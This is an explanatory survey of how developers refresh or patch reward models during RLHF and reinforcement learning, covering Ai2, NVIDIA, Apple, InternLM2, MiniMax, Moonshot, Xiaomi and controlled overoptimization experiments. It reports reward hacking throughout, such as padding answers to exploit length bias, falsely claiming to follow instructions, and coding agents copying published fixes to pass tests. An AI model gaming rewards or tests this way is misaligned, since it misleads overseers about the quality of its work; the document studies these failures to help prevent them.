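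There is much less reason to refresh a reward model when a program scores answers by comparing the final number with the correct one, because the program stays equally accurate throughout training.

PPO's value model still started from a trained reward model. The value model is a second network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, so that PPO can reinforce answers that do better than expected. Starting it from a general reward model gave the best results on GSM8K and the highest average scores. The value model kept learning throughout the run, so some of the reward model's weights did change along with the policy. But they changed to predict the program's scores, not to judge which answers were good. When the team added the reward model's scores to the program's, performance on GSM8K fell and average scores became noisier.

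Verifiable rewards did not prevent overoptimization. As the team weakened the KL penalty, policies moved further from the starting model, and their average scores across all benchmarks usually dropped. Some versions of the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the one Ai2 released, but did worse elsewhere. Lambert and colleagues also found overoptimization on the prompts with constraints. A program can check a constraint accurately and still measure only part of what makes an answer good, since a response with exactly the three paragraphs requested can be useless.

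New judgements would not fix this, since the program already gives correct results for what it checks. The team relied on the KL penalty and on choosing a checkpoint from before the end of the run. This stage brought modest gains. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 64.4 to 64.8 on average, while its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.1.

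### Olmo 3 and the end of the trained reward model

Ai2 went further in the same direction with the Olmo models, which it pretrains itself. Olmo 2 used much the same preference pipeline as Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, whose DPO data needed no judge. Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, wrote every preferred answer, and a tiny model from the same family wrote every rejected one. The team assumed that the bigger model's answer was better.

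The method worked even though none of these answers came from Olmo. In a test on a development version, fine-tuning on the strong model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's, raised it to 72.9. So a policy can gain from preference training without human judgements, a reward model or any answers of its own. The gains were largest in mathematics and code, where better reasoning is easy to measure, and the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

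Reinforcement learning followed, on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers to mathematics, code and instruction-following prompts. For the general chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, an unmodified Qwen3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. This judge stayed the same throughout. The team used a form of GRPO, which needs no value model, so the trained reward model had no remaining use.

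The team also removed the KL penalty and reported that this did not cause overoptimization, which it guarded against by mixing tasks. A policy trained only on checkable instructions got better at following them but worse on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares chat answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. A policy trained on the full mixture followed instructions about as well and kept its AlpacaEval score. It also earned less reward during training in each area than policies trained on that area alone, yet did no worse on the benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues therefore suggest that mixing prevents some reward hacking.

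The defence has limits. The final reinforcement learning stage raised the MATH score of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the version without visible reasoning, from 86.6 to 93.4, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8, even though chat prompts made up more than a quarter of the Instruct training set. But a longer run for the reasoning model, released as Olmo 3.1 Think, raised its score from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests constraints absent from the training data. The model evidently learned something general about following instructions from extended training against fixed, checkable rewards. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the reverse when they trained for longer against a fixed, learned reward.

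Such training has spread well beyond Ai2. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a language model usually does the grading, so the risk of an exploitable judge has not entirely gone away. The paper also notes that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets and so cannot show what any one of them contributes. It reports an experiment that trained a separate copy of the model on each of five datasets and compared every copy with the original on the same tasks. The Nemotron and Tülu reports do not isolate the effect of refreshing the reward model in this way.

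### What NVIDIA did next

NVIDIA also adopted verifiable rewards, but it kept a learned reward model for open-ended conversation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before it scores them. NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for this role, using reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3 (a successor to HelpSteer2), synthetic safety data, and public votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from many companies' models.

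NVIDIA argues that generative reward models handle unfamiliar answers better than standard ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. If that is right, a policy can train for longer before the reward model needs refreshing. As evidence, NVIDIA cites earlier research and shows that the reward model's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test set rose as it was trained. A more direct test would have measured its accuracy on the policy's answers from the end of the RLHF run.

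A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same Qwen3 model, again trained with HelpSteer3, to score a different policy. It compared every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt, then adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus to answers that were both good and concise, to stop answers from growing longer and more expensive. Rules like these can replace a refresh, but only for flaws the developer already knows about. Anthropic or Meta would have had to wait for annotators to mark down long answers and for the next reward model to learn from those ratings.

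NVIDIA also combined the kinds of tasks that its earlier models had learned in separate stages of reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all of them at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking, which agrees with Ai2's experience. Its evidence is that benchmark scores rose steadily during training, but these scores measure reward hacking only indirectly.

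Learned rewards were one part of the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June 2026. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, and the training of more than ten specialised teacher models. In the last step, known as on-policy distillation, Ultra wrote answers and the teachers guided it token by token. This method always uses fresh answers from the current policy, but the teachers take the place of a reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide also lists RLHF as part of the training.

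The reward model for that RLHF was new. According to NVIDIA's model card, reposted by the hosting company FriendliAI, it is a fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and NVIDIA used it to train that same model. Presumably it began as an earlier checkpoint. Meta had likewise started its Llama 2 reward models from chat model checkpoints. Starting from a checkpoint gives the reward model the policy's knowledge but no new judgements of the policy's answers.

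NVIDIA kept RLHF for Nemotron 3.5 Super in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists it as one of several training stages, along with verifiable rewards and distillation from specialised teachers, including teachers for alignment. The smaller model released with it, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, went through only supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards, with no RLHF.

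## How do other developers describe updating a reward model during training?

Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models at regular intervals, and Apple did much the same for the language models behind Apple Intelligence. Other developers update a reward model when they find a policy exploiting it, or keep updating it while the policy trains. Scheduled updates can correct exploits the developer never noticed, if annotators mark down the answers that use them, but the updates may come too late. Updating in response to a known exploit can be quick, but someone has to spot the exploit first. Continuous updating avoids both delays, but people can seldom judge answers fast enough, so the new judgements usually have to come from a program or another model.

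*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes scheduled updates to Apple's reward model. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, describes scheduled updates combined with quick patches for exploits. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes updates triggered by monitoring, and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes continuous updates.

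| Report | When the reward model changes | Exploit described | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunter and colleagues | After each batch of human comparisons | None | Not given |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | After each round | Several, none of them named | 20 to 100 comparisons per exploit, over three rounds |
| *MiniMax-M1* | When monitoring detects padded answers | Longer answers earn more reward | Not given |
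| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Throughout reinforcement learning | None in the critic | Not given |

In describing these methods, none of the four reports compares the result with a run that left the reward model alone.

### Apple's model committee

Apple ran several rounds of RLHF, each of which went as follows:

1. Apple put together a "model committee" of its most promising recent models. It had trained some by supervised fine-tuning, some by rejection sampling, some by DPO or a variant of it, and some by reinforcement learning. The committee also included the best models from earlier rounds.
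2. Annotators compared pairs of answers from the committee. They also graded each answer separately for how well it followed instructions and whether it was truthful, harmless and the right length.
3. Apple refreshed the reward model with the new batch.
4. It trained a new set of models with the same range of algorithms and formed the next committee from the results.

Gunter and colleagues call this way of collecting comparisons one of the most important lessons of the project. Anthropic had also shown crowdworkers responses from several policies at once, but those policies were snapshots from successive RLHF runs. Apple's models were trained in different ways, so they probably had different faults. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may exploit a weakness in the reward model that a DPO policy, which never queries the reward model, does not. Training the reward model on annotators'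 comparisons of the two can help correct that weakness.

Apple found that methods that learn from rejected answers, such as DPO and reinforcement learning, improved mathematics and other reasoning more, while rejection sampling improved writing and instruction following more. It therefore had every model in the committee answer each prompt several times and used the latest reward model to pick the best answer. Apple used more than a million of the committee's answers to train its small on-device model. The small model's training therefore depends heavily on the newest reward model. The more answers the reward model chooses from, the more likely it is to give one of them a high score by mistake, and the small model then learns from that answer.

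Apple doesn't give the number of rounds or comparisons, identify an exploit, or report the reward model's accuracy before and after a refresh. Its human evaluation covers the finished models. On 1,393 prompts, for example, the larger model beat GPT-3.5 more than half the time and tied 27.4% of the time. That is a good result for the whole procedure, but it doesn't measure how much the refreshes contributed.

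Apple's follow-up, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a reward model trained on comparisons of answers to text and image prompts, alongside a program that checks mathematics. Apple again compared results before and after the whole RLHF stage, and saw significant gains, especially in human preference.

### InternLM2's fast and slow paths

Human annotators may still be judging the latest policy's answers when the next round of RLHF starts. The InternLM2 team addressed this problem by updating the reward model in two ways, which it called the slow path and the fast path.

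The slow path is a scheduled refresh modelled on Anthropic's. The team sampled answers from the supervised model and from early and late in PPO training, paired them, and had professional annotators choose between them. Each round started with all the human preferences available at the time. These might not include any for the current round's policies, so the slow path could be a round behind.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes a fast path for correcting reward hacking. After each round of PPO, the team looked for patterns of reward hacking, which it expected to be easy to find by then. For each pattern, it built pairs contrasting answers from early and late in the round, and added them to the reward model's training data. According to the report, 20 to 100 pairs were enough to significantly protect the reward model against a pattern.

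That is a very small number. The reward model's main training set had up to 2.4 million pairs, so 100 patches amount to about one pair in 24,000. One possible reason that so few could work is the team's unusual loss function, which gives less weight to pairs the reward model already gets right:

loss = −w · log P, with w = (1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))²

Here P is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice. If P is 0.9, the weight w is 0.04 and the loss is about 0.004. If the reward model prefers the wrong answer and P is 0.2, the weight is 1 and the loss is 1.6. The mistake therefore counts about 380 times as much as the correct prediction, compared with 15 times under the ordinary loss. The team introduced this weighting to avoid overfitting on easy pairs and doesn't connect it with the patches, but a patch is by definition a pair that the reward model gets wrong. Some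 exploits are also easy to learn to recognise. For example, a reward model might not need many examples to learn to detect a stock phrase at the end of every answer.

The patches could have side effects. The policy presumably learned some useful things during the round along with the exploit, so if the early answer always wins, the reward model may learn to mark down those improvements too. To avoid this, the pairs could differ only in the exploit, like the summaries that OpenAI's researchers had tested with and without a pointless closing question. With only 20 to 100 pairs the damage is probably small, but the report includes no test of this.

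The team ran three rounds and collected "thousands of preference patches and online preference data". That figure combines patches with other comparisons, so readers can't tell from it how many exploits the team found. The report also doesn't name any exploits or give the reward model's error rate on a pattern before and after the patch.

It instead says that PPO training stayed remarkably stable, partly because of these updates. But the team also used a KL penalty, mixed pretraining data into PPO, trained the value model for 50 iterations before letting the policy change, and picked the best checkpoints on validation data. Any of these could have made training more stable. Stable training also doesn't rule out the policy exploiting the reward model, because the reward can rise steadily while the answers get worse.

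### Keeping the scale the same

When developers replace the reward model between rounds, the new model's scores may be more widely spread than the old one's, a problem the Anthropic and Meta papers barely discuss. If every gap between scores doubles while the KL coefficient β stays at 0.01, the effect on the policy is the same as cutting β to 0.005. The policy will then move further from its starting point than the developers intended.

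The InternLM2 team dealt with this by adding a second loss, which keeps every score x between −5 and 5:

penalty = −( log(x + 5) + log(5 − x) )

The penalty is −3.2 for a score of zero, −2.2 for a score of 4 and about 0 for a score of 4.9, and it rises without limit as the score approaches 5. The team gave it a weight of 0.02, so it matters little except near the ends of the range. Because the range was fixed, the team did not have to adjust its PPO settings for each new reward model.

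Apple's loss has a similar effect, though Apple adopted it to make use of how strongly annotators preferred the winning answer. For each strength of preference, Apple set a target probability p that the reward model should predict. With d for the gap between the two scores, the loss is

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

which is lowest when d = log( p / (1 − p) ).

| Annotator's rating of the winner | Target probability | Best gap between scores |
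|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The ordinary loss has no such stopping point, because widening the gap between scores always lowers it a little further. Meta's margin for Llama 2 pushed the scores even further apart. Gunter and colleagues found that soft targets worked better than a margin in their experiments. Soft targets also make it easier to compare reward models from successive rounds, since a score gap of 1.1 should mean "slightly better" in both.

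### MiniMax-M1 and the preference for long answers

MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. MiniMax first trained it on tasks that a program can check, then gradually added about 25,000 general tasks that needed a reward model. The reward model was generative, like NVIDIA's. For questions with a known answer that can be worded in many ways, it graded how well the policy's answer matched the known one. For open-ended requests, it compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave −1 if it was worse, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better.

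MiniMax found that its reward model rated longer outputs above concise ones that might have been better, regardless of reasoning quality. A policy trained against this kind of reward model can get more reward just by writing longer answers. Under the three-point scale, padding raises the reward whenever it changes a rating from "similar" to "better", but an answer already rated better than its reference gains nothing from more padding.

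MiniMax tried to fix the reward model before reinforcement learning began. It added training answers of varied length and quality, included adversarial examples to expose weaknesses, and changed the model's architecture. It also had good offline tests, including a benchmark of human judgements. For questions with known answers, it checked how often the reward model picked a correct answer from several samples when at least one was correct. Yet *MiniMax-M1* reports that these offline measures frequently failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning.

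An offline test uses answers that were not optimized to score well with the reward model, so it can miss a bias that a policy later exploits during reinforcement learning.

MiniMax therefore monitored the policy during training and recalibrated the reward model immediately if outputs grew longer without a matching gain in task success or depth of reasoning. Length alone would have been a poor warning sign, since MiniMax wanted the model to think at length about hard problems and later raised its output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. The company also clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores on the policy.

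*MiniMax-M1* does not explain what recalibration involved. It could have meant retraining on new judgements, which would be a refresh, or something simpler, such as changing the judge's instructions or subtracting a correction for length. The section on length bias also does not state what threshold triggered recalibration or how often this happened, and it does not plot answer length before and after.

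The type of correction matters, because one that reduces length bias on average can increase it among answers to the same prompt, where it matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a published method that estimates the effect of length on a reward model's scores and subtracts it. Across a pool of answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the link with length became stronger than it had been without correction for three of four leading reward models on AlpacaEval, which now scored shorter answers higher, and for all four on the school mathematics of GSM8K, where they scored longer answers higher.

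Training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because most methods reward an answer for scoring higher than the others. MiniMax's alarm has the advantage of monitoring the policy itself rather than a correlation in a fixed set of answers. It would detect a policy that went back to padding, but might miss one that had started to leave out useful material.

### What a reported exploit is evidence for

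An exploit in a developer's report supports refreshing the reward model, but it is also evidence against the reward model in use at the time. For PPO to learn a hacking pattern, InternLM2's reward model must have given high scores to bad answers, and it would presumably have kept doing so without an update. After the first round, however, the team had already refreshed the reward model. If the later rounds needed patches too, as the report suggests, then refreshing let the team fix exploits after they appeared but did not keep the policy from finding new ones.

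MiniMax had tried several times to remove the length bias from its reward model, but the policy still learned to exploit the bias.

These cases are therefore strong evidence that policies exploit reward models in large-scale training, but weaker evidence that updating the reward model solves the problem. To show that an update worked, a developer would have to report that the new reward model scores the bad answers lower and that the policy then stops producing them. Even then, the policy might be exploiting another flaw in the reward model that nobody had noticed.

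Reported exploits are also a poor basis for ranking developers. Apple describes none, perhaps because its refreshes prevented them, nobody looked for them, or Apple chose not to publish them. A developer with good monitoring will tend to find more exploits than one with no monitoring, and may still have the better reward model.

### Kimi K2's self-updating critic

Moonshot AI went further than MiniMax by updating the judge throughout reinforcement learning. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 judged its own answers, acting as both the policy (which Moonshot calls the actor) and the reward model (the critic).

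Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 to judge answers using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The training loop then had two parts:

1. On general prompts, the actor wrote several answers. The critic compared them in pairs against a set of written rubrics and ranked them, and the ranking supplied the reward.
2. On prompts with checkable answers, the actor also wrote several answers, and a program or test supplied the reward. Moonshot used these answers and their results to keep updating the critic.

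The second part meets the definition of a refresh, since the critic learns from new judgements of the current policy's answers. But programs make these judgements, and only for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Moonshot hopes that getting better at judging checkable work will also make the critic better at judging essays and advice. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes this as grounding the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data, so that its standards change as the policy does.

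Updating the critic on checkable tasks might teach it to distrust confident writing in general, because it would regularly see confident, well-written solutions turn out to be wrong. The updates are also inexpensive and always use the policy's latest answers, which no team of annotators could match. But maths problems can't train a critic to recognise a sentimental poem or an insincere apology. If the policy learned to exploit how the critic scores poetry, the checkable tasks would not directly correct the problem. When Ai2 updated a reward model once with mathematical comparisons, it didn't help even with mathematics, though the method was different.

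Another risk is that K2 may approve its own factual errors, because the same model writes and judges the answers. For factual claims, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find sentences that the supplied context did not support.

K2's training objective penalises movement away from the previous policy, rather than from the starting model as the usual KL penalty does. This limits how far the policy moves in each step, but not how far it moves in total. An additional loss on hand-picked examples pulled the model back towards good answers, but this set-up still relies more than most on the critic staying accurate as the policy changes.

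Moonshot also tried to prevent reward hacking directly. Some of the critic's rubrics are "prescriptive" rules written for this purpose, and for tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot added a check for false claims of having followed an instruction. Such rules can work from the start of training, but only against tricks that developers have anticipated.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why an accurate critic may not be enough. It compared a model trained on rubric rewards with the model it started from. Strong judges preferred the trained model when scoring answers by the rubric, but preferred the original when judging overall quality without it. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, but it gave credit for covering every point and did less to penalise wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors, so the policy learned to cover every point. Updating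 the judge would not fix this unless someone also rewrote the rubric. K2's critic has some protection because Moonshot lets it weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgment of answer quality, but this also makes the reward harder to predict.

In describing the loop, Moonshot doesn't say how often it updated the critic, how accurate the critic was at any stage, or how the policy would have performed with a frozen critic. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 user votes, the finished model ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena website. As with Apple's human evaluation, the ranking reflects everything Moonshot did, not just the critic updates.

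### Repairs that leave the reward model alone

Developers also respond to exploits by changing the tasks, the prompts or the rules around a reward model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this in detail for agents that carry out tasks such as fixing software bugs. A common exploit was to find and copy a published fix instead of working out the repair. The agent then passed the tests and earned its reward without showing that it could do the task.

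Xiaomi removed traces of the solutions from the training environments and restricted network access. It then repeatedly ran a "hack agent" to search for remaining loopholes and closed the ones the agent found, until it found no more. Several of these repairs exposed further weaknesses. Because the policy might still discover shortcuts the hack agent had missed, Xiaomi also audited the policy's work regularly during training and repaired the environments again based on what it found. Confirmed hacks earned no reward, but the policy could still be rewarded for undetected ones.

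This is close to InternLM2's fast path, with the environment in place of the reward model. For general office tasks, Xiaomi used a fixed copy of its own supervised model as the judge that applied the rubrics, to keep scores consistent during the run. Moonshot instead updated K2's judge during training. A fixed judge makes it easier to tell whether the policy has improved, but an updated one may be harder to exploit.

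*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, adapts the prompts to a fixed reward model. Its developers used Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, with a penalty that grew with the length of the answer. They found that the complex instructions in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset were hard for the reward model to score consistently during training, and trained the released model on prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data instead. This keeps the policy where the reward model is more reliable, but trains it on simpler requests. Every five steps, they also checked the reward on prompts outside the training set. This check could detect overfitting to the training prompts, but if the same reward model gives the scores, it can't detect a policy that is exploiting that model.

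Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative reward models and ordinary reward models that output a score, which reduces the risk of relying on any one of them. It describes the score-based models as efficient to train with but easier to exploit through superficial patterns. Zhipu also found that training only on model-written answers led to wordy, formulaic prose, so it added answers by human experts as examples of style.

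The research paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an automated search for exploits. While the policy trains against a reward model, a second language model reads the policy's answers, concentrating on those that training is reinforcing, and adds any new hacking patterns it finds to a list of behaviours to penalise. A judge checks every new answer against the current list, and changes to the list take effect from the next batch. This could respond to new exploits much faster than a team that inspects the policy after each round, though it depends on the second model recognising them. The paper also plots reward and benchmark scores for this method alongside those for a run with the reward model alone. Apple, MiniMax, Moonshot and the InternLM2 team do not give this comparison for their own updates.

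## How severely did these rounds test refresh, and what do controlled experiments find?

Developers report between one and fifteen rounds, but the number of rounds is a poor measure of how strongly a policy was optimized against its reward model. Most of Meta's rounds used the reward model only to choose among answers a policy had already written, which leaves little room for overoptimization. Controlled experiments, which replace human labellers with a model, can apply much stronger optimization. They find that retraining the reward model reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it, although they use far smaller models than the companies do.

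| Report | Rounds | Was the reward model retrained? | How its scores reached the policy | Where each round's policy started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | One continuous run | Yes, 19 times during the run | PPO | Carried on from its current state |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Four | Yes | PPO | Supervised model |
| Bai and colleagues | About five, weekly | Yes | PPO | The same starting model |
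| Touvron and colleagues (Llama 2) | Five versions | Yes, number of times not given | Rejection sampling, with PPO added after V4 | Base model |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Six | Yes, every round | Selection of fine-tuning data | Pretrained model |
| Nie and colleagues | 15 versions | Yes, every four to six weeks in late 2024 | Data selection, then online DPO or GRPO | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Gunter and colleagues (Apple) | Several | Yes, after each batch | Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning | Unclear |
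| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | Three | Yes, with added patches | PPO | Unclear |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | Three of RPO | No sign of it | Scores on pairs of answers | Previous round's checkpoint |
| Lambert and colleagues (Tülu 3) | One | No | PPO, in side experiments | Only one round |
| *MiniMax-M1* | One continuous run | Recalibrated, by an unstated method | Reinforcement learning | Carried on from its current state |
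| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | One continuous run | Yes, on checkable answers | Reinforcement learning | Carried on from its current state |

### How far selection moves a policy

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy can be worked out exactly. Take all the answers a policy might give to a prompt and let u be the share of them that score below a particular answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is how many times more likely selection makes an answer of rank u. KL divergence is the average log of that ratio over the selected answers, and log u averages −1/n over them, so

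KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, and repeated answers make the true figure smaller.

Llama 3's reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers, or 1.4 to 2.4 nats. Anthropic's rejection-sampling data usually used 16 answers, or 1.8 nats. The smaller of Stiennon and colleagues' two final PPO policies ended at 18 nats, and best-of-n would need about 180 million answers per prompt to reach that.

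However, a nat of KL divergence represents more optimization pressure under best-of-n than under PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same gain in reward, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. They advise against using KL to compare different methods. The gap between 2 nats and 18 therefore overstates how much less pressure best-of-n applies than PPO.

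Selection can also build up over several rounds. If a policy learned to reproduce the best of 30 answers perfectly, and the same reward model then picked the best of 30 from that policy, the result would be the best of 900, at 5.8 nats. Six such rounds would reach 19.4 nats. Llama 3's six rounds surely added less selection than that, since fine-tuning imitates imperfectly and Meta mixed in other data. Meta also changed the reward model between rounds, so an answer that one version overrated did not necessarily get the same advantage from the next, whereas a frozen reward model would have applied the same errors in all six rounds.

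### How many answers PPO scored

In Llama 2's PPO stage, the reward models scored between 102,400 and 204,800 answers. In Anthropic's split-data test, the scores of two reward models began to diverge after about 150,000 samples, which is in the middle of that range. The two numbers can only be compared loosely, so they don't show that Meta stopped about where exploitation begins.

A sample count measures how many answers the reward model scored. How far the policy moved also depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the scale of the rewards, all of which differed. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty, but Meta used one.

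Anthropic also trained each of its reward models on only about 70,000 comparisons, while Meta had collected 1.4 million by the end, which should have delayed exploitation of its reward model. But Meta's PPO started from a policy already shaped by four rounds of selection, so exploitation may have needed less further optimization. Anthropic's figure also comes from a test in which reward models, not people, judged very short answers.

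Only the last of Llama 2's five versions used PPO, so Meta did not report the most direct test of refresh, which is to train with PPO, retrain the reward model on the resulting answers, and train with PPO again. Anthropic and the InternLM2 team did this, and Meta did something similar for its character chatbots with other reinforcement learning algorithms. All three saw signs of reward model exploitation despite the refreshes. Anthropic's final reward model overrated its policies, InternLM2's needed patches, and V12 of the chatbot earned high scores while its users engaged less.

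### The rise and fall of gold reward

Most controlled work on this question follows the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, who used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

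With d for the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n sampling followed

gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

and reinforcement learning followed d · (α − β · log d), the curve behind the prediction about repeated rounds. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The fall is therefore slower with reinforcement learning, so a developer can overshoot the peak by more before the policy is worse than when it started.

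Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting ordinary noise, because some answers score well by luck and so the true gain is smaller than the predicted one from the start. They attribute β mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers, which get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimize more.

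In Gao and colleagues' analysis, refreshing the reward model helps only with β. At a fixed total distance, extra rounds bring diminishing gains, as the log k term implies. But if the policy may also travel further, k rounds move the peak k times further out and make it k times as high, because each round repeats the first round's gain. They say that this result must fail beyond some number of rounds.

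They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. If that holds for larger models, the penalties in the companies' reports limited how far a policy moved but did not make the reward model harder to exploit at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

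### What later work has revised

Training without a reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence for the formula's exact shape. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

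Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, dealt with a gap in the 2022 laws, which gave no clean rule for the amount of preference data. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that in a simplified model

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of gold rewards and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit, whatever the training method.

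They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. More data of the same kind therefore brings rapidly shrinking gains. The number of comparisons grew about tenfold over Llama 2's last nine batches, which would raise the data limit in the formula by 9% if p is 1, and by more if p is small.

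This strengthens the case for collecting different comparisons instead of just more of them. But the proof assumes that the pairs to judge are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, whereas a refresh deliberately collects answers that an earlier reward model scored highly. Aouad and colleagues leave that kind of collection to future work, and their experiments involve a single round with no retraining.

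### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the multi-round experiment called for in the 2022 paper. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating RLHF. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models being tested had 70 million or 160 million.

In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most set-ups eight times with different random seeds, and one set-up four times. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of Anthropic's, so the policies were free to change a lot.

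When the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model each time and trained the reward model on all the data so far, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold reward narrowed from round to round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. When the researchers compared the full distributions of the two scores rather than just the averages, they found that the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

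Each of these policies was trained from the same supervised model, so freezing the reward model for four rounds would only have repeated the first round. The first round therefore serves as a frozen-reward control, which the companies' reports lack. Beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, first-round policies collapsed to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies kept positive scores.

The researchers varied three design choices.

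They trained the reward model on the newest 1,000 preference comparisons alone, on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds, or on everything. Using everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the last round it also meant four times as much data, which may explain its lead. The other two options kept the amount of data fixed, and both still avoided the first round's collapse. The published algorithm also reuses the same instructions in every round, so fresh answers are the most likely reason for the improvement. Anthropic's test with equal-sized datasets could not establish this because the prompts had changed too.

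The experiments compared using only the newest reward model, averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights into one. With 70 million parameters, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved results the most, and by the fourth round their results were close to those from pooling all the data.

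The experiments compared three starting points for each round's policy: the supervised model, the previous round's policy, and a blend of the previous policy and the model it had started from. The supervised model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized early and could not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With blending, results improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

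A better reward model was therefore not enough to repair a damaged policy. One reason is that prolonged training narrows the range of a policy's answers, so it has little left to explore when the reward model improves.

### Which of these choices the companies made

Anthropic and Meta mostly followed what turned out to be the safer approach. Both pooled old and new comparisons and went back to an earlier model instead of continuing from the last policy. But Meta's restarts were less complete than those in the simulation, because each new policy learned from the previous one's answers. This may be closer to blending than to a clean restart.

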